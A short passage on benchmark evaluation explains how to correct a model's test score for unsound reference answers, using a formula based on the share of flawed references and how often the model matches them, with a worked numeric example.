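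A random sample of the whole test would also supply the numbers that the formula needs. The reviewers would count the unsound references to estimate w, and check how often each model had matched them to estimate its m. The model's accuracy on the sound questions is then

p = (S − wm) / (1 − w)

If the score is 86 per cent and w is 0.10, p is 95.6 per cent when m is 0 and 90 per cent when m is 0.5. Estimating only w therefore leaves more than five points of uncertainty about how good the model is.
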